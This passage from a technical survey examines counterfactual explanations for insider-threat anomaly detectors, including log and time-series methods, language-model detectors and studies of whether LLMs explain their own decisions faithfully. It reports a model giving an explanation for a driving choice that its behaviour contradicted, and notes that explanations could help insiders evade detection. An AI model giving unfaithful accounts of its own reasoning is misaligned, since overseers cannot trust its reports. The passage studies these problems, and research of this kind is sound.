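Cheng and colleagues chose CFDet's settings using a separate set of labelled sequences, 5,782 of them anomalous. CFDet therefore needs labels for tuning, though not for training, and few companies have that many confirmed cases.

The high recall also applies only to sequences that the detector flagged. The detector missed about 36% of the anomalous CERT sequences, and explanation methods can't highlight entries in sequences that raised no alert. When Cheng and colleagues counted the missed sequences in the preprint, CFDet's recall fell from 91% to 55%, so a reviewer who reads only the highlighted entries would miss nearly half of the malicious activity.

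### Logs that could not have happened

Deleting one entry can make another impossible. If a mask removes the USB insertion but keeps the copies, the remaining log shows files going to a drive that nobody connected. CFDet has no rule against this. The detector may not treat the missing insertion as anomalous either, because many 20-entry sequences begin in the middle of a session, so its training data probably includes copies without an earlier insertion.

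Deletion can also make a normal log look anomalous. In tests on normal logs from the Hadoop file system, *ContraLog* (2026) found that deleting some messages had little effect on the anomaly score, but deleting most of them caused a large increase. The order of messages was more flexible. A search that only deletes entries may therefore fail where replacing one would work.

*Generating Counterfactual Explanations Under Temporal Constraints* (Buliga, Di Francescomarino and colleagues, 2025) builds rules about order into the search for counterfactuals. Its main example is an estate agency that uses a model to predict whether an applicant will end up renting a flat. An automatic check must come before any manual check, and staff must contact an applicant by the same means throughout. Only two of the five counterfactuals for one failed application could happen at this agency. Of the other three,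 one puts the manual check first and two mix phone calls with text messages or emails.

Their method translates each rule into an automaton, a small diagram of states that changes state as it reads the log. For the rule "no copying to a USB drive before someone inserts one", the states are "no drive", "drive connected" and "rule broken". A genetic algorithm then proposes replacements, and a variant called Online accepts one only if it leads to the same state as the original entry:

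- A web visit can replace the email, because the state is "no drive" before and after both. A copy cannot, because it would break the rule.
- Any activity can replace the copies, because the drive is already connected.
- Nothing can replace the USB insertion, because no other activity leads from "no drive" to "drive connected".

The result might be a log in which the worker inserts the drive, visits two websites and logs off. Buliga and colleagues prove that the counterfactual obeys the rules if the original log does. But Online is stricter than it needs to be, since the insertion could also be replaced once the copies are gone. The method also keeps the length of the log fixed, so it can replace copies with other actions but can't simply remove them.

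A faster variant, aPriori, never changes an activity that appears in a rule. This may be acceptable for an estate agency, but in the USB example it would leave both the insertion and the copies unchanged, so the explanation could never identify the copying as the reason for the alert. Security teams are most likely to write rules about the activities they worry about.

Buliga and colleagues tested the method on models that predict the outcome of claims and loan applications, not on anomaly detectors. When an ordinary genetic algorithm included satisfying the rules as one of several goals, its counterfactuals satisfied them 80% to 99% of the time on average. In one set of loan applications, with rules that covered half of all activity types, the ordinary algorithm changed 7.1 entries on average, Online 2.2 and aPriori 1.1. aPriori changed fewer entries partly because it is allowed to change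 so few.

Rules about order do not determine what the worker would have done instead. Without a USB drive, someone who wanted the files at home might have emailed them. *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez, 2021) addresses such knock-on effects. It looks for the best alternative sequence that differs from the real one in at most *k* actions, using a model of how each action changes the situation. The paper tests this method on data from cognitive behavioural therapy. An employer would need a comparable model of how staff work, which is much harder to get than a log. The CFDet preprint leaves causal relationships to future work.

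### Numerical time series

Some monitoring systems record a quantity at regular intervals, such as the megabytes a worker uploads each minute. The counterfactual for such a series is another series. *Counterfactual Transition Graphs* (2026) groups the methods by how they produce it: some alter the flagged series directly, some paste in patterns from other series, and some return a similar real series from the other class. Most of this research explains classifiers, not anomaly detectors. *Scalable Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series via Policy Learning* (2026) presents one of the newest methods, which uses reinforcement learning, as CFDet does, and produces each counterfactual in a single step after training.

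Sulem, Donini and colleagues (2022), in *Diverse Counterfactual Explanations for Anomaly Detection in Time Series*, produce a whole set of curves for each alert. Their search follows the gradient from the flagged curve for 1,000 steps and returns up to 100 of the versions that the detector would not flag. A chart shows these as a band, coloured by anomaly score, so a reader can see how far the values would have had to move. They offer two versions of the search:

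- ICE (Interpretable Counterfactual Ensemble) changes the values directly and penalises large changes and jagged curves.
- DPE (Dynamically Perturbed Ensemble) blurs each value with its neighbours.

Both assume that normal curves are fairly smooth. This may be true of a server's workload, but people often work in bursts. A smooth counterfactual for a worker who uploads 40 files in one minute might show uploads spread evenly over time, which could be more unusual than the burst.

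*Counterfactual Explanation for Auto-Encoder Based Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (Srinivasan, Singapura Ravi and colleagues, 2025) deals with several signals at once. Its method changes only the signals that the detector, an autoencoder, reconstructs poorly. On data from a water-pump test rig, this reduced the share of changed signals from 100% to 16%, while validity fell from 72% to 67%. On data from a truck, the share fell from 99% to 17%, and validity rose from 93% to 99%. In one truck example, a signal had gone flat, and the counterfactual made it move together with a related signal again, which pointed to a broken sensor.

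The selection rule would suit user activity less well. It selects a signal only if the signal's error stays high for more than 90% of the stretch, so it would miss a worker who copied files for two minutes of an hour-long stretch.

### Explanations of false alarms

Most flagged people have done nothing wrong, so a reviewer mainly needs explanations of false alarms. The CFDet experiment on CERT hardly tested these. In the preprint, every CERT sequence that the detector flagged was truly anomalous, so there were no false alarms to explain. The published version adds OC4Seq, whose precision on CERT was 99.5%, so about 1 in 200 of its alerts was false. Cheng and colleagues do not report separate results for those false alarms.

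More false alarms would not have solved the problem. A false alarm contains no malicious entries, so the scoring of explanations counts every highlighted entry as a mistake. Yet something in the sequence raised the detector's score, and a good explanation should identify it. If a detector flags a technician for a rare but authorised repair, highlighting the repair is faithful to the detector and shows the reviewer what to check.

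Rare but legitimate activity may be the usual cause of false alarms. *LogNEO* (2026) describes a manual inspection of 50 false alarms from a detector for Hadoop file system logs. Valid but rare operations, such as emergency data recovery, caused 62% of them. Another 28% came from software that had given two different messages the same code, and the rest came from randomness in the model. A counterfactual could name a rare operation but not show that it was legitimate. If the software had miscoded a message, the counterfactual could lead the reviewer to an entry whose original text doesn't match its code.

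The time-series studies did generate counterfactuals for false alarms. Sulem and colleagues report them in an appendix, for one detector on performance data from internet companies. ICE failed to find a counterfactual for 19.6% of true alarms but for none of the false ones. The researchers conclude that false alarms seem easier to explain, probably because these alarms lie closer to the threshold, and leave them out of the main evaluation. But DPE failed more often on false alarms (8.8%) than on true ones (3.9%). ICE also made larger changes on average for false alarms, although this average excludes the true alarms for which it found no counterfactual.

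Srinivasan and colleagues found no such difference on the pump data. Their method produced a valid counterfactual for 68% of true alarms (1,885 of 2,788) and 68% of false ones (1,068 of 1,573). On this evidence, finding a valid counterfactual does not help a reviewer judge whether an alert is correct.

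## Detectors built on language models

A language model takes text as input, so an employer can give it a whole day of activity along with the worker's department and role. One can investigate what would change the output of a detector built on such a model in three ways: edit the text and score it again, edit the model's internal state while it processes the original text, or ask a language model what would have changed its output. Editing the text or asking the model can produce a counterfactual record, but editing the internal state cannot, because the result does not correspond to any day of work.

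### From a day of activity to a score

Angdembay audits detectors trained on the CERT data. The text for each day starts with a profile of calendar details, the worker's place in the organisation and simulated personality scores. It then lists the number of sessions and counts of the activities in each one. The main detector is Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose model with publicly downloadable weights. Angdembay fine-tuned it (trained it further) on about 288,000 days from workers who were not insiders, so that it would predict ordinary days well. The score averages −log *p* over tokens, which are pieces of the text.

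The profile counts towards this average. Suppose a day has 60 profile tokens and 40 behaviour tokens. For a worker with a rare job and a routine day, the profile tokens average 1.5 and the behaviour tokens 0.5, so the score is 0.6 × 1.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 1.1. For a colleague with a common job and a very odd day, the profile tokens average 0.5 and the behaviour tokens 1.5, so the score is 0.9 and the colleague ranks below the worker with the routine day.

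Angdembay uses AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how often this happens. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen incident day scores higher than a randomly chosen normal day, with ties counting half, so guessing gives 0.5. If two incident days score 3 and 5 and three normal days score 1, 2 and 4, the incident day scores higher in five of the six pairs, and the AUROC is 0.83.

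The usual version pools all workers' days. In this dataset, 99.5% of the pooled pairs compare days from two different people. The within-user version compares each insider's incident days only with that insider's normal days, then averages over the 70 insiders.

| Tokens counted in the score | Pooled AUROC | Within-user AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.663 | 0.684 |
| Profile only | 0.464 | 0.523 |
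| Behaviour only | 0.843 | 0.851 |

Counting only behaviour raised the within-user AUROC from 0.684 to 0.851 and improved the ranking for 58 of the 70 insiders. The original score therefore partly reflected who the worker was. The fix takes little computation because the model's predictions stay the same and only the averaging changes. But AUROC does not involve a threshold, so these figures don't measure how many false alarms the change would prevent.

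### Editing the text

Even when the score excludes the profile, the model processes the profile before the behaviour, so its predictions about behaviour can still depend on it. Angdembay tested this by giving each of the 1,362 incident days another worker's profile and keeping the behaviour the same. The average −log *p* of the behaviour tokens rose by 0.15, which means their probabilities fell by about 14%. Without the fine-tuning, the swap made almost no difference, so fine-tuning had evidently taught the detector which behaviour to expect from which kind of worker.

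This can be reasonable, because ordinary work differs between jobs. It also means that an explanation such as "the same day would have been normal for an administrator" could be true of this detector. The experiment did not include a search for such explanations. Replacement profiles were chosen without regard to how similar they were to the original, and no day was checked against an alert threshold.

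Anyone who can run the detector could search for a counterfactual by editing the text and scoring it again. However, if the score is an average over tokens, adding easily predicted tokens can lower it and removing them can raise it. For example, if a day's text has 100 tokens with an average score of 1.0, and edits leave the probabilities of the other tokens unchanged, removing 10 tokens that average 0.2 leaves a total of 98 over 90 tokens, so the score rises to 1.09. Adding 50 such tokens instead lowers it to 110/150, or 0.73. A search could therefore correctly find that the worker would have avoided the alert by doing more routine work in addition to everything else they did. This is a poor explanation for a reviewer, and it could help an insider evade the detector.

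### Editing the internal state

As a language model processes a token, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, 4,096 of them in Qwen3-8B. A sparse autoencoder, a separate small network, rewrites such a list as a combination of a few "features", or recurring patterns in the numbers. Angdembay applied a sparse autoencoder to the changes that fine-tuning had made to these lists. The explanation consisted of the five features whose activity on incident days most exceeded their activity in a reference population. These features do not necessarily represent insider behaviour.

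On release r6.2, changing the reference population or giving every insider equal weight replaced many of the selected features. The original five features were active on only 14 of the 73 incident days held back for testing, and those 14 days came from two people. The features chosen with equal weights were active on 39 of the 73 days and for all five insiders, but one person accounted for most of the difference that led to their selection. On r4.2, one person accounted for 83% of the activity of one of the five features among the insiders used for selection.

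Angdembay then set the five features to zero inside the model. This worsened its predictions of behaviour on incident days by 4.4 millinats per token, so the model does use these features. (A millinat is a thousandth of a unit of −log *p*. The profile swap had an effect of about 150 millinats.) But relative to removing five other active features, removing these five did 4.6 millinats less damage on incident days than on matched normal days. If the features represented misconduct, one would expect removing them to do more damage on the days when misconduct took place.

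Another test, closer to a counterfactual, replaced the features' values on an insider's day with values from an innocent worker's day. The swap did not "repair" the predictions, although an earlier analysis had suggested it would. Values from innocent workers made the predictions worse than values from other insiders did, relative to the same swap with the five comparison features.

### The control edit and the tipping radius

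Almost any disturbance of a model's internal state can make its predictions worse, so a removal needs something to be compared with. The main part of Angdembay's audit uses a stricter comparison, called a control edit:

1. Remove the selected features and measure how much worse the predictions of behaviour become.
2. Consider all edits that leave the selected features as they were, change the other active features just as the removal did, and are no larger than the removal. Choose the one closest to the removal.
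3. Apply that control edit instead and measure the predictions again.
4. Subtract the second effect from the first. The difference, called the contrast, is the effect credited to the features.

"Closest" requires a distance measure, as it does for records. One standard measure weights changes in all neurons (the numbers in the list) equally, and another scales each change by the neuron's typical size. The two measures can select different control edits and so give different contrasts. The tipping radius is the smallest change to the distance measure that is predicted to make the contrast disappear.

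An invented case with four neurons shows the calculation. Suppose the contrast is 4 millinats. The model's gradients show how fast the contrast changes as the logarithm of each neuron's weight in the distance rises, and these rates are +5, +5, −5 and −5. Lowering the first two logarithms by 0.2 and raising the other two by 0.2 changes the contrast by −4, which erases it. The largest and smallest shifts are 0.4 apart, so the tipping radius is 0.4. In general,

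tipping radius = 2 × |contrast| / (sum of the absolute rates)

which here is 8/20. A shift of this size changes the relative cost of any two neurons by a factor of at most *e*^0.4, or about 1.5. If the two standard distances are 5 apart on the same scale, the radius is 8% of the gap between them.

Angdembay ran this test 34 times on seven language models. In 33 runs, the tipping radius was at most 18% of the gap. Because the radius is a prediction from gradients, Angdembay also rebuilt the control edits with the changed distance in each run. In those 33 runs, the change in distance removed at least 58% of the contrast or reversed it. Random changes of the same size usually moved the contrast by 11% or less, because shifts in hundreds of neurons mostly cancel out. An auditor who tried a few random alternatives would therefore have called the result robust.

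The finding is less damaging to feature explanations than it may sound, because the distance that erases the contrast is a worst case that can be found only by already knowing the outcome. In the main runs, switching between the two standard distances changed the contrast's size by up to 46% but left its sign unchanged. In a later rerun of one model, the size changed by a factor of 2.4. The main danger is that someone with an interest in the result could pick a distance that produces the result they want. Angdembay therefore recommends fixing the distance before seeing any outcomes and reporting the tipping radius.

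The 34 runs also provide less evidence about insider-threat detectors than the total suggests, because only eight used models fine-tuned as detectors. The other 26 used general-purpose models that processed web text, CERT days or security logs. Among the eight, the contrast was often too small to measure, and only the run on Qwen3-8B showed clearly that the changed distance eliminated it. A detector based on Gemma-3-1B was also the one exception to the 18% figure, with a radius that was 74% or 93% of the gap depending on the starting distance. The test can't be run on every alert either. For a detector based on Llama-3.2-1B, only 3 of 600 days had suitable control edits.

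Angdembay notes that the CERT data are limited and that no analysts or monitored workers took part, so nobody knows whether such an audit would improve decisions. The study also tests internal features rather than counterfactual records, so it never proposes a different day of activity or checks whether that day would have avoided an alert.

Internal features may not help to predict what an edit to the text would do. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested this on general-purpose models in *Would this change your answer?*. They looked for surprising answers and edited the prompts to find the causes. One model misdescribed what a piece of code did in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after they renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". They then asked another model, Claude Opus 4.8, to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. Neither features from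 sparse autoencoders nor two other tools that interpret internal states improved its predictions.

The descriptions these tools produced usually mentioned both what was edited and the behaviour, but almost never a causal link between them. These experiments did not involve anomaly scores, but they give little reason to expect that a reviewer could tell from a list of active features which change to a record would clear an alert.

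### Asking the model for its own counterfactual

A reviewer might prefer simply to ask, "What would have had to be different?" Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, put this question to seven models, including GPT-4.1, o3 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. The models first made a yes-or-no prediction in one of three tasks:

- whether a person earns over $50,000, given their age and education
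- whether a house costs over $1.5 million, given its area and its numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors
- whether a person has heart disease, given their age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol

Each task had fewer than 2,000 possible inputs, and the researchers ran every model on all of them, so they knew which counterfactual was nearest. They tested each answer by giving the changed case to the same model in a new conversation. The results for o3 show the general pattern. Distances are fractions of the largest possible distance, and each cell gives the figures for income, house prices and heart disease in that order.

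| Result for o3 | Asked for a counterfactual | Asked for the smallest change |
|---|---|---|
| Valid answers | 100% in each task | about 40% |
| Average distance beyond the nearest counterfactual, valid answers only | 0.16, 0.42, 0.50 | 0.02, 0.01, 0.02 |
| Exactly the nearest counterfactual | 4%, 0%, 0% | 26%, 24%, 17.5% |

Without further instructions, the models made huge changes. To turn a cheap house into an expensive one, o3 chose the largest possible house with the most rooms and floors 46% of the time. The equivalent for an alert would be "if the worker had copied nothing and never logged in at night", which is true but useless. When the researchers asked for the smallest change, the models mostly changed too little, which is worse because the answer looks precise. A reviewer might read that copying 145 files instead of 150 would have avoided the alert, when the detector would have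 flagged both.

Mayne and colleagues ruled out unstable predictions as the cause of the invalid answers, since 91% of those they rechecked for Llama 3.3 70B stayed invalid under 50 rewordings of the task. They also ruled out difficulty with arithmetic, at least for the best models, because o3 always identified the closest of four cases when asked to. None of 30 written reasoning traces from a DeepSeek model included an attempt to predict the model's own response to the changed case. The traces instead described the prediction as coming from some other system. Instructing the model to predict its own responses raised validity only from 21% to 23%.

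These tasks had at most four features, while an activity record can have dozens. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025) had already found that a language model's predictions often disagree with the counterfactuals it writes.

### Newer tests and results in favour

Larger models seem to be better at generating counterfactuals, at least for ordinary prose. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, asked ten models with 1 to 72 billion parameters to reverse their own judgements by minimally editing a text. The models judged whether film reviews were positive or negative and whether one sentence followed from another. The share of successful edits rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. For film reviews, the smallest Llama model succeeded 4%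 of the time and the largest 89%.

Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the contrast with the earlier study, in which more capable models did no better. Replacing "dull" with "engaging" can reverse a review without requiring knowledge of where the model's decision boundary lies. Activity counts are more like house prices, because changing the prediction requires finding a number that crosses the boundary.

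Kalyvas and colleagues also tried asking each model to name the decisive words before editing them. The resulting edits were usually smaller and overlapped more with the words that human annotators had marked as evidence. They conclude that this approach made the edits less faithful, but their figures are mixed. Averaged over all tests, 63% of these edits worked, compared with 62% for the plain request. The success rate fell consistently only for the three largest Qwen models, by up to 11 points. For those models, at least, the explanations looked better to a human reader but described the model less accurately.

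The strongest evidence in favour of self-explanation comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, with the same lead author as the study of decision boundaries. They tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. Each model judged a case, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its answer in its own words. A second model then predicted what the first would decide about a similar real case, once with the explanation and once without. If the explanation raises the accuracy of these predictions from 80% to 86%, it has removed 30% of the errors:

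gain = (0.86 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = 0.30

The gains ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanation also helped 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points more than one written by a different model that had given the same answer. This suggests that models have some knowledge of themselves that an outsider lacks.

The two results are compatible because a model may be able to identify blood pressure as a factor without being able to identify which reading would have changed its answer. Some explanations are still badly wrong. Between 5% and 15%, depending on the model, led all five predicting models to the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 let a car drive on into four men instead of swerving into four women and explained that it would not take active measures, but it swerved when the sexes were swapped.

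Models made the predictions in that study. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) used human participants as well, and Mayne, Kang and colleagues describe its findings as positive.

Training may further improve models' accounts of their own behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict whether an edit to a prompt would change their own behaviour, and the models also improved on kinds of prompts absent from the training. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) reports that when a model is trained to explain itself, its explanations can track changes in its behaviour that its training examples did not cover.

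### When the answer and the score are separate

None of these self-explanation tests used an anomaly detector. A detector that only adds up token probabilities doesn't explain its alerts in words, so an employer would probably ask a chatbot to do it. The chatbot would lack whatever advantage a model has in explaining its own output, but it could still suggest useful counterfactuals if someone tests each one on the detector.

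A system that produces both a score and an explanation can have the same problem. D'Amicantonio and Bondarev (2026), in *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector*, examined Holmes-VAU, which scores surveillance-style video and describes what is unusual in it. They gave it three videos, each with an ordinary prompt and with one asking what would be anomalous if some element were absent.

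| Video | Explanation under the counterfactual prompt | Anomaly scores |
|---|---|---|
| Robbery | Changed, but still mentioned the person it was told to ignore | Nearly identical |
| Earthquake | Changed from a car accident to a normal street scene | Below 0.2 both times |
| Strong wind | Still described a tornado with strong winds | Nearly identical |

The scores barely changed, whether or not the explanation did. This result comes from only three videos. The prompt did not alter the video, so a score computed from the images should change little. This also means the answers cannot explain the score, because the system described the street without an earthquake but had not scored a video of such a street.

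D'Amicantonio and Bondarev edit a detector's input to find out what its score depends on. One network summarises a video as a graph of agents, actions and outcomes. They remove part of the graph, and a second network uses the rest to regenerate the numerical features that the detector takes as input. In tests on real surveillance footage, removing the chains that led to an outcome lowered the AUROC of six detectors by 4.2 to 6.8 percentage points. Removing the same number of randomly chosen items changed the AUROC by at most 1.5 points, although it altered the features about as much.

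The design of the editing tool strongly affected this result. When the researchers trained the first network without an objective that makes it sensitive to missing outcomes, both kinds of removal had the same small effect. When they added a similar objective to the second network, random removals often did at least as much damage as targeted ones. The method measures how much a detector depends on content across a whole set of videos, so it can't explain an individual alert.

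## Many valid counterfactuals for one alert

The two-column detector from earlier flagged a worker with 150 files and 4 nights because files/50 + nights/2 came to 5, above the threshold of 4. If we count only whole numbers no higher than the worker's own, 680 other records would not have set off the alert. All but three of them change more than necessary. Those three have 2 fewer nights, 50 fewer files, or 1 fewer night and 25 fewer files, and undoing any part of these changes brings the alert back.

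Researchers call this multiplicity. One alert usually has many valid counterfactuals, and the reviewer sees the few that a method picks. Multiplicity has four sources:

- There are usually several ways across one detector's boundary, as in this example.
- Methods have different aims, such as the fewest changes or the most plausible record, so they return different counterfactuals for the same detector.
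- Two detectors can be equally accurate overall and still disagree about particular records, so a change that clears the alert on one may not clear it on the other.
- An employer may retrain the detector on newer logs, and a counterfactual for the old version may fail on the new one.

### A varied set from one method

Wachter and colleagues suggested that several diverse counterfactuals may often help more than the closest one. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan built this idea into DiCE, which they introduced in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (2019). DiCE searches for *k* counterfactuals *c*₁, …, *c*ₖ together. *Evaluating counterfactual explanations using Pearl's counterfactual method* (2023) gives the quantity it minimises:

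(1/*k*) Σ yloss(*f*(*c*ᵢ), *y*) + (λ₁/*k*) Σ dist(*c*ᵢ, *x*) − λ₂ · diversity(*c*₁, …, *c*ₖ)

The first term penalises counterfactuals that miss the desired output *y*, the second keeps them close to the original record *x*, and the third rewards differences between them.

The diversity term is the determinant of a matrix of the similarities between each pair of counterfactuals. Similarity is usually defined as 1/(1 + the distance between the two counterfactuals). For a set of two, the determinant is 1 minus the square of their similarity, so it is 0 when they are identical and approaches 1 as they move apart.

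The table below applies this to the worker's alert, with MADs of 20 files and 1 night. It uses DiCE's default weights, which *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) gives as 0.5 for proximity and 1 for diversity. None of the records triggers the alert, so the first term is taken as zero. A lower total is better.

| Pair | Average distance from the original | Distance between the two | Diversity | Total |
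|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 fewer nights, listed twice | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 fewer nights; 50 fewer files | 2.25 | 4.5 | 0.97 | 0.16 |
| 2 fewer nights; 1 fewer night and 25 fewer files | 2.13 | 2.25 | 0.91 | 0.16 |

The last two pairs score almost the same because the reward hardly grows once two counterfactuals are moderately far apart. A reviewer would probably prefer the pair that gives two separate reasons, but DiCE rewards distance between records whether or not their reasons differ.

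A set can also include invalid counterfactuals, which don't change the detector's decision. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* reports that 96% to 100% of DiCE's counterfactuals were valid on three datasets with the default weights. On hospital-triage data, the figure ranged from 68% to 99%, depending on the setting. Software should therefore test every counterfactual on the detector before a reviewer sees it.

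### Disagreement among methods

*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) builds on an earlier comparison of ten counterfactual methods. The earlier researchers asked how much control someone would have over an explanation just by choosing the method. For each of 40 datasets, they trained a random forest and a neural network, then ran every method on 200 records.

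By choosing among methods, a provider had a great deal of control over which features an explanation mentioned. On average, the provider could keep a particular feature out of an explanation for more than 99.6% of features. The provider could include a particular feature for 62% to 63% of them. For one person in a set of census data, the provider could leave out any of the 14 features and include any of 13. With only two of the methods, the provider could still leave out 57% of the features and include 86%.

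A short explanation leaves out most features, so the 99.6% is less surprising than it looks. The 62% is more informative, though a few methods that change many features contribute a lot to it. A typical explanation from one of these, GeCo, changed about 74% of the features. The type of classifier made almost no difference, but the comparison did not include anomaly detectors.

Methods can produce different counterfactuals for the same alert without any of them being wrong. Each valid counterfactual correctly describes one way to change the output, but not everything the output depends on.

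### Choosing the convenient answer

A company may prefer some true explanations to others. In the earlier example, the contractor's status added 1 point to the score. Permanent status, 50 fewer files or 2 fewer nights would each clear the alert. A company that doesn't want to reveal how it treats contractors can show only the explanation about nights. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, argue that such explanations give decision makers unchecked power.

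Hinns and colleagues define cherry-picking as giving an explanation that is not the best under the provider's own ranking. If the company ranks explanations by the number of changes, the contractor's three explanations tie, so the ranking also needs a tie-breaking rule. A provider can get around the definition by looking at the candidates before announcing a ranking that puts its favourite first.

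Hinns and colleagues tested whether an auditor would notice if a provider claimed to minimise the number of changes but secretly avoided changing sex, relationship or marital status. In their simulation, the auditor had the provider's code and random seeds. All the explanations for the first 10 records of a census dataset were consistent with the claim, but 8 of those for the first 100 were not.

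Without the random seeds, an auditor will find it much harder to detect that a provider has selected which explanations to show, because DiCE's random search gives different results on every run. In 25 of 100 paired comparisons, the search that avoided the sensitive features needed fewer changes on average than the unrestricted search. The auditor therefore can't infer such selection from the quality of the explanations. Even with an exact rerun, the auditor can't find out which other runs the provider tried and discarded.

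Slack and colleagues also warn in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021) that a counterfactual may mislead because someone designed the system to produce misleading ones, even if nobody selects among the results afterwards.

### Counterfactuals with no data behind them

Some counterfactuals are valid only because a detector behaves arbitrarily where it has seen no data. Suppose an autoencoder was trained on staff who copy fewer than 50 files a month, but happens to reconstruct a record with 900 files accurately. A search starting from a worker who copied 800 could return that record. That counterfactual would be valid, but nothing in the training data suggests that copying 900 files is normal, and another equally accurate detector might well flag it.

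Laugel and colleagues called such explanations "unjustified" in a 2019 conference paper, which the survey *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) lists. An unjustified explanation may also be implausible, but its flaw is that the detector had no evidence for its output, not that the record looks strange.

Accepting only real records as counterfactuals would avoid this, but few pairs of real records differ in just one or two features. *Good Counterfactuals and Where to Find Them* (2020) compared all pairs of records in 20 classic datasets. In one dataset, with 15.6 million pairs, the share that differed in at most two features rounded to 0%. In another, with 19 million pairs, it was 1.5%. For data like these, a counterfactual that changes only one or two features will nearly always be an invented record.

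### Equally accurate models

Most research on multiple models concerns algorithmic recourse, advice to people such as refused loan applicants on how to get a better decision. *Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity* (Jabbari, 2026) measured how much harder it is to satisfy several models than one. One test used 24 similarly accurate logistic regression models trained on German credit data and limited the size of the change an applicant could make.

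| Requirement | Share of cases in which it could be met |
|---|---|
| One model accepts a change (average over the models) | 92.5% |
| Every model accepts some change, but not necessarily the same one | 64.4% |
| All 24 models accept the same change | 57.2% |

Most of the drop comes from applicants whom at least one model would refuse whatever change they made within the limit. Requiring one change to work for all the models accounts for only another 7 percentage points. When Jabbari raised the limit from 2 to 5 units, the proposed method found a change that worked for all 24 models in 99.7% of cases.

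The shortest changes are the most fragile because they stop right at a boundary. In another test on the same data, Jabbari searched for the shortest change that was valid for all of 12 neural networks. The search succeeded in 94% of cases, but none of the changes it found was also valid for all of 50 further networks. Jabbari's own method, which uses the permitted change to gain a safety margin, passed this severe test in 20% of cases.

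Jabbari included applicants whom at least half of the models rejected, so some models may have accepted an applicant from the start. Similarly, an equally accurate detector might never have raised a given alert.

### What no method can guarantee

Amgoud and Cooper examined nine axioms (formal requirements) for counterfactual methods and found seven combinations of them that no method can satisfy for every record and every classifier. One of these results means that no method can always name a part of the record where any change would change the decision.

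The two-column detector proves this. Naming only "nights" fails because changing 4 nights to 3 leaves the alert in place, and naming only "files" fails because changing 150 files to 149 does too. Naming both fails because a record with 149 files and 3 nights still triggers the alert, with a score of 4.48. The detector has no other columns to name, so a method must either give no answer or break the guarantee.

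The conflict disappears if every column holds only yes or no, since each value can then change in only one way. It also doesn't arise for the contractor if every other employment status would clear the alert, because "Had this person not been a contractor" is then a complete explanation.

The axioms separate five types of counterfactual:

| Type | What it states about an alert | Always exists? |
|---|---|---|
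| Global necessary reason | Every flagged record contains these values | No |
| Sceptical necessary reason | Any change to this part of the record clears the alert | No |
| Global sufficient reason | No record with these values sets off an alert | Yes |
| Sceptical sufficient reason | The same, but using only values the flagged record lacks | No |
| Credulous sufficient reason | Putting these new values into this record clears the alert | Yes |

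Nearly all existing methods produce the last type. A global sufficient reason is guaranteed to exist only because it may list an entire unflagged record, so it can be very long. Necessary reasons are shorter, and one can replace a whole list of counterfactuals, but some alerts have none. A better search algorithm can't change this, so the remaining options are to show more than one answer or control how one is chosen.

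### Several answers, or a range

Showing several counterfactuals makes an explanation less sensitive to small changes in the record. In the earlier LOF example, the detector flags a worker who copies more than 2.5 but less than about 6 gigabytes. For a worker at 4.2 gigabytes, the nearest counterfactual is to copy less, and for a worker at 4.3 it is to copy more. If the explanation gives both options, both workers receive the same explanation. Leofante and Potyka (2024) show in *Promoting Counterfactual Robustness through Diversity* that reporting several counterfactuals can guarantee this kind of stability. However, the number needed can be prohibitively large, so they use diversity to select a manageable set.

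A set of counterfactuals can also expose a bias. Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues imagine an applicant who could get a loan with $10,000 more income, or with $1,000 more and a different gender. Comparing the two explanations shows the size of gender's effect, which neither shows alone.

A longer list is harder to review, since five counterfactuals for a record with 20 columns give a reviewer up to 100 values to compare with the original. *Using LLMs for Explaining Sets of Counterfactual Examples to Final Users* (2024) notes that such sets offer useful options only if people understand them properly, and proposes using language models to explain them. A longer list also reveals more about the detector, which an insider could use to avoid detection. Barocas and colleagues describe a tension between making explanations useful and keeping the model hidden.

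A range such as "between 0 and 2 nights, with everything else the same" covers three counterfactuals in one line. In a user study by Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, ranges were the only type of explanation that significantly improved people's estimates compared with no explanation.

Ranges over several columns are easier to misread. In the two-column detector, no record with at most 125 files and at most 3 nights sets off an alert. But stating the range this way wrongly suggests that 150 files and 2 nights would set one off. The software also has to make sure that every record in the range escapes the alert, not just those at its corners, because some detectors flag records that lie between two unflagged ones.

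### Robustness to a new model

Another option is to accept only counterfactuals that would still work after the model is retrained. *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) requires at least a chosen fraction of retrained models to agree on the new output. The explanation stays as short as before, but the change it describes is usually larger.

Suppose retrained versions of the two-column detector have thresholds between 3.5 and 4.5. A counterfactual that remains valid under all of them must score at most 3.5, which requires 3 fewer nights instead of 2. This is sensible advice for a worker planning next month, but it overstates to a reviewer what the detector required when it raised the alert. A stored copy of that version of the detector would serve the reviewer better, because anyone can use it to check the original counterfactual.

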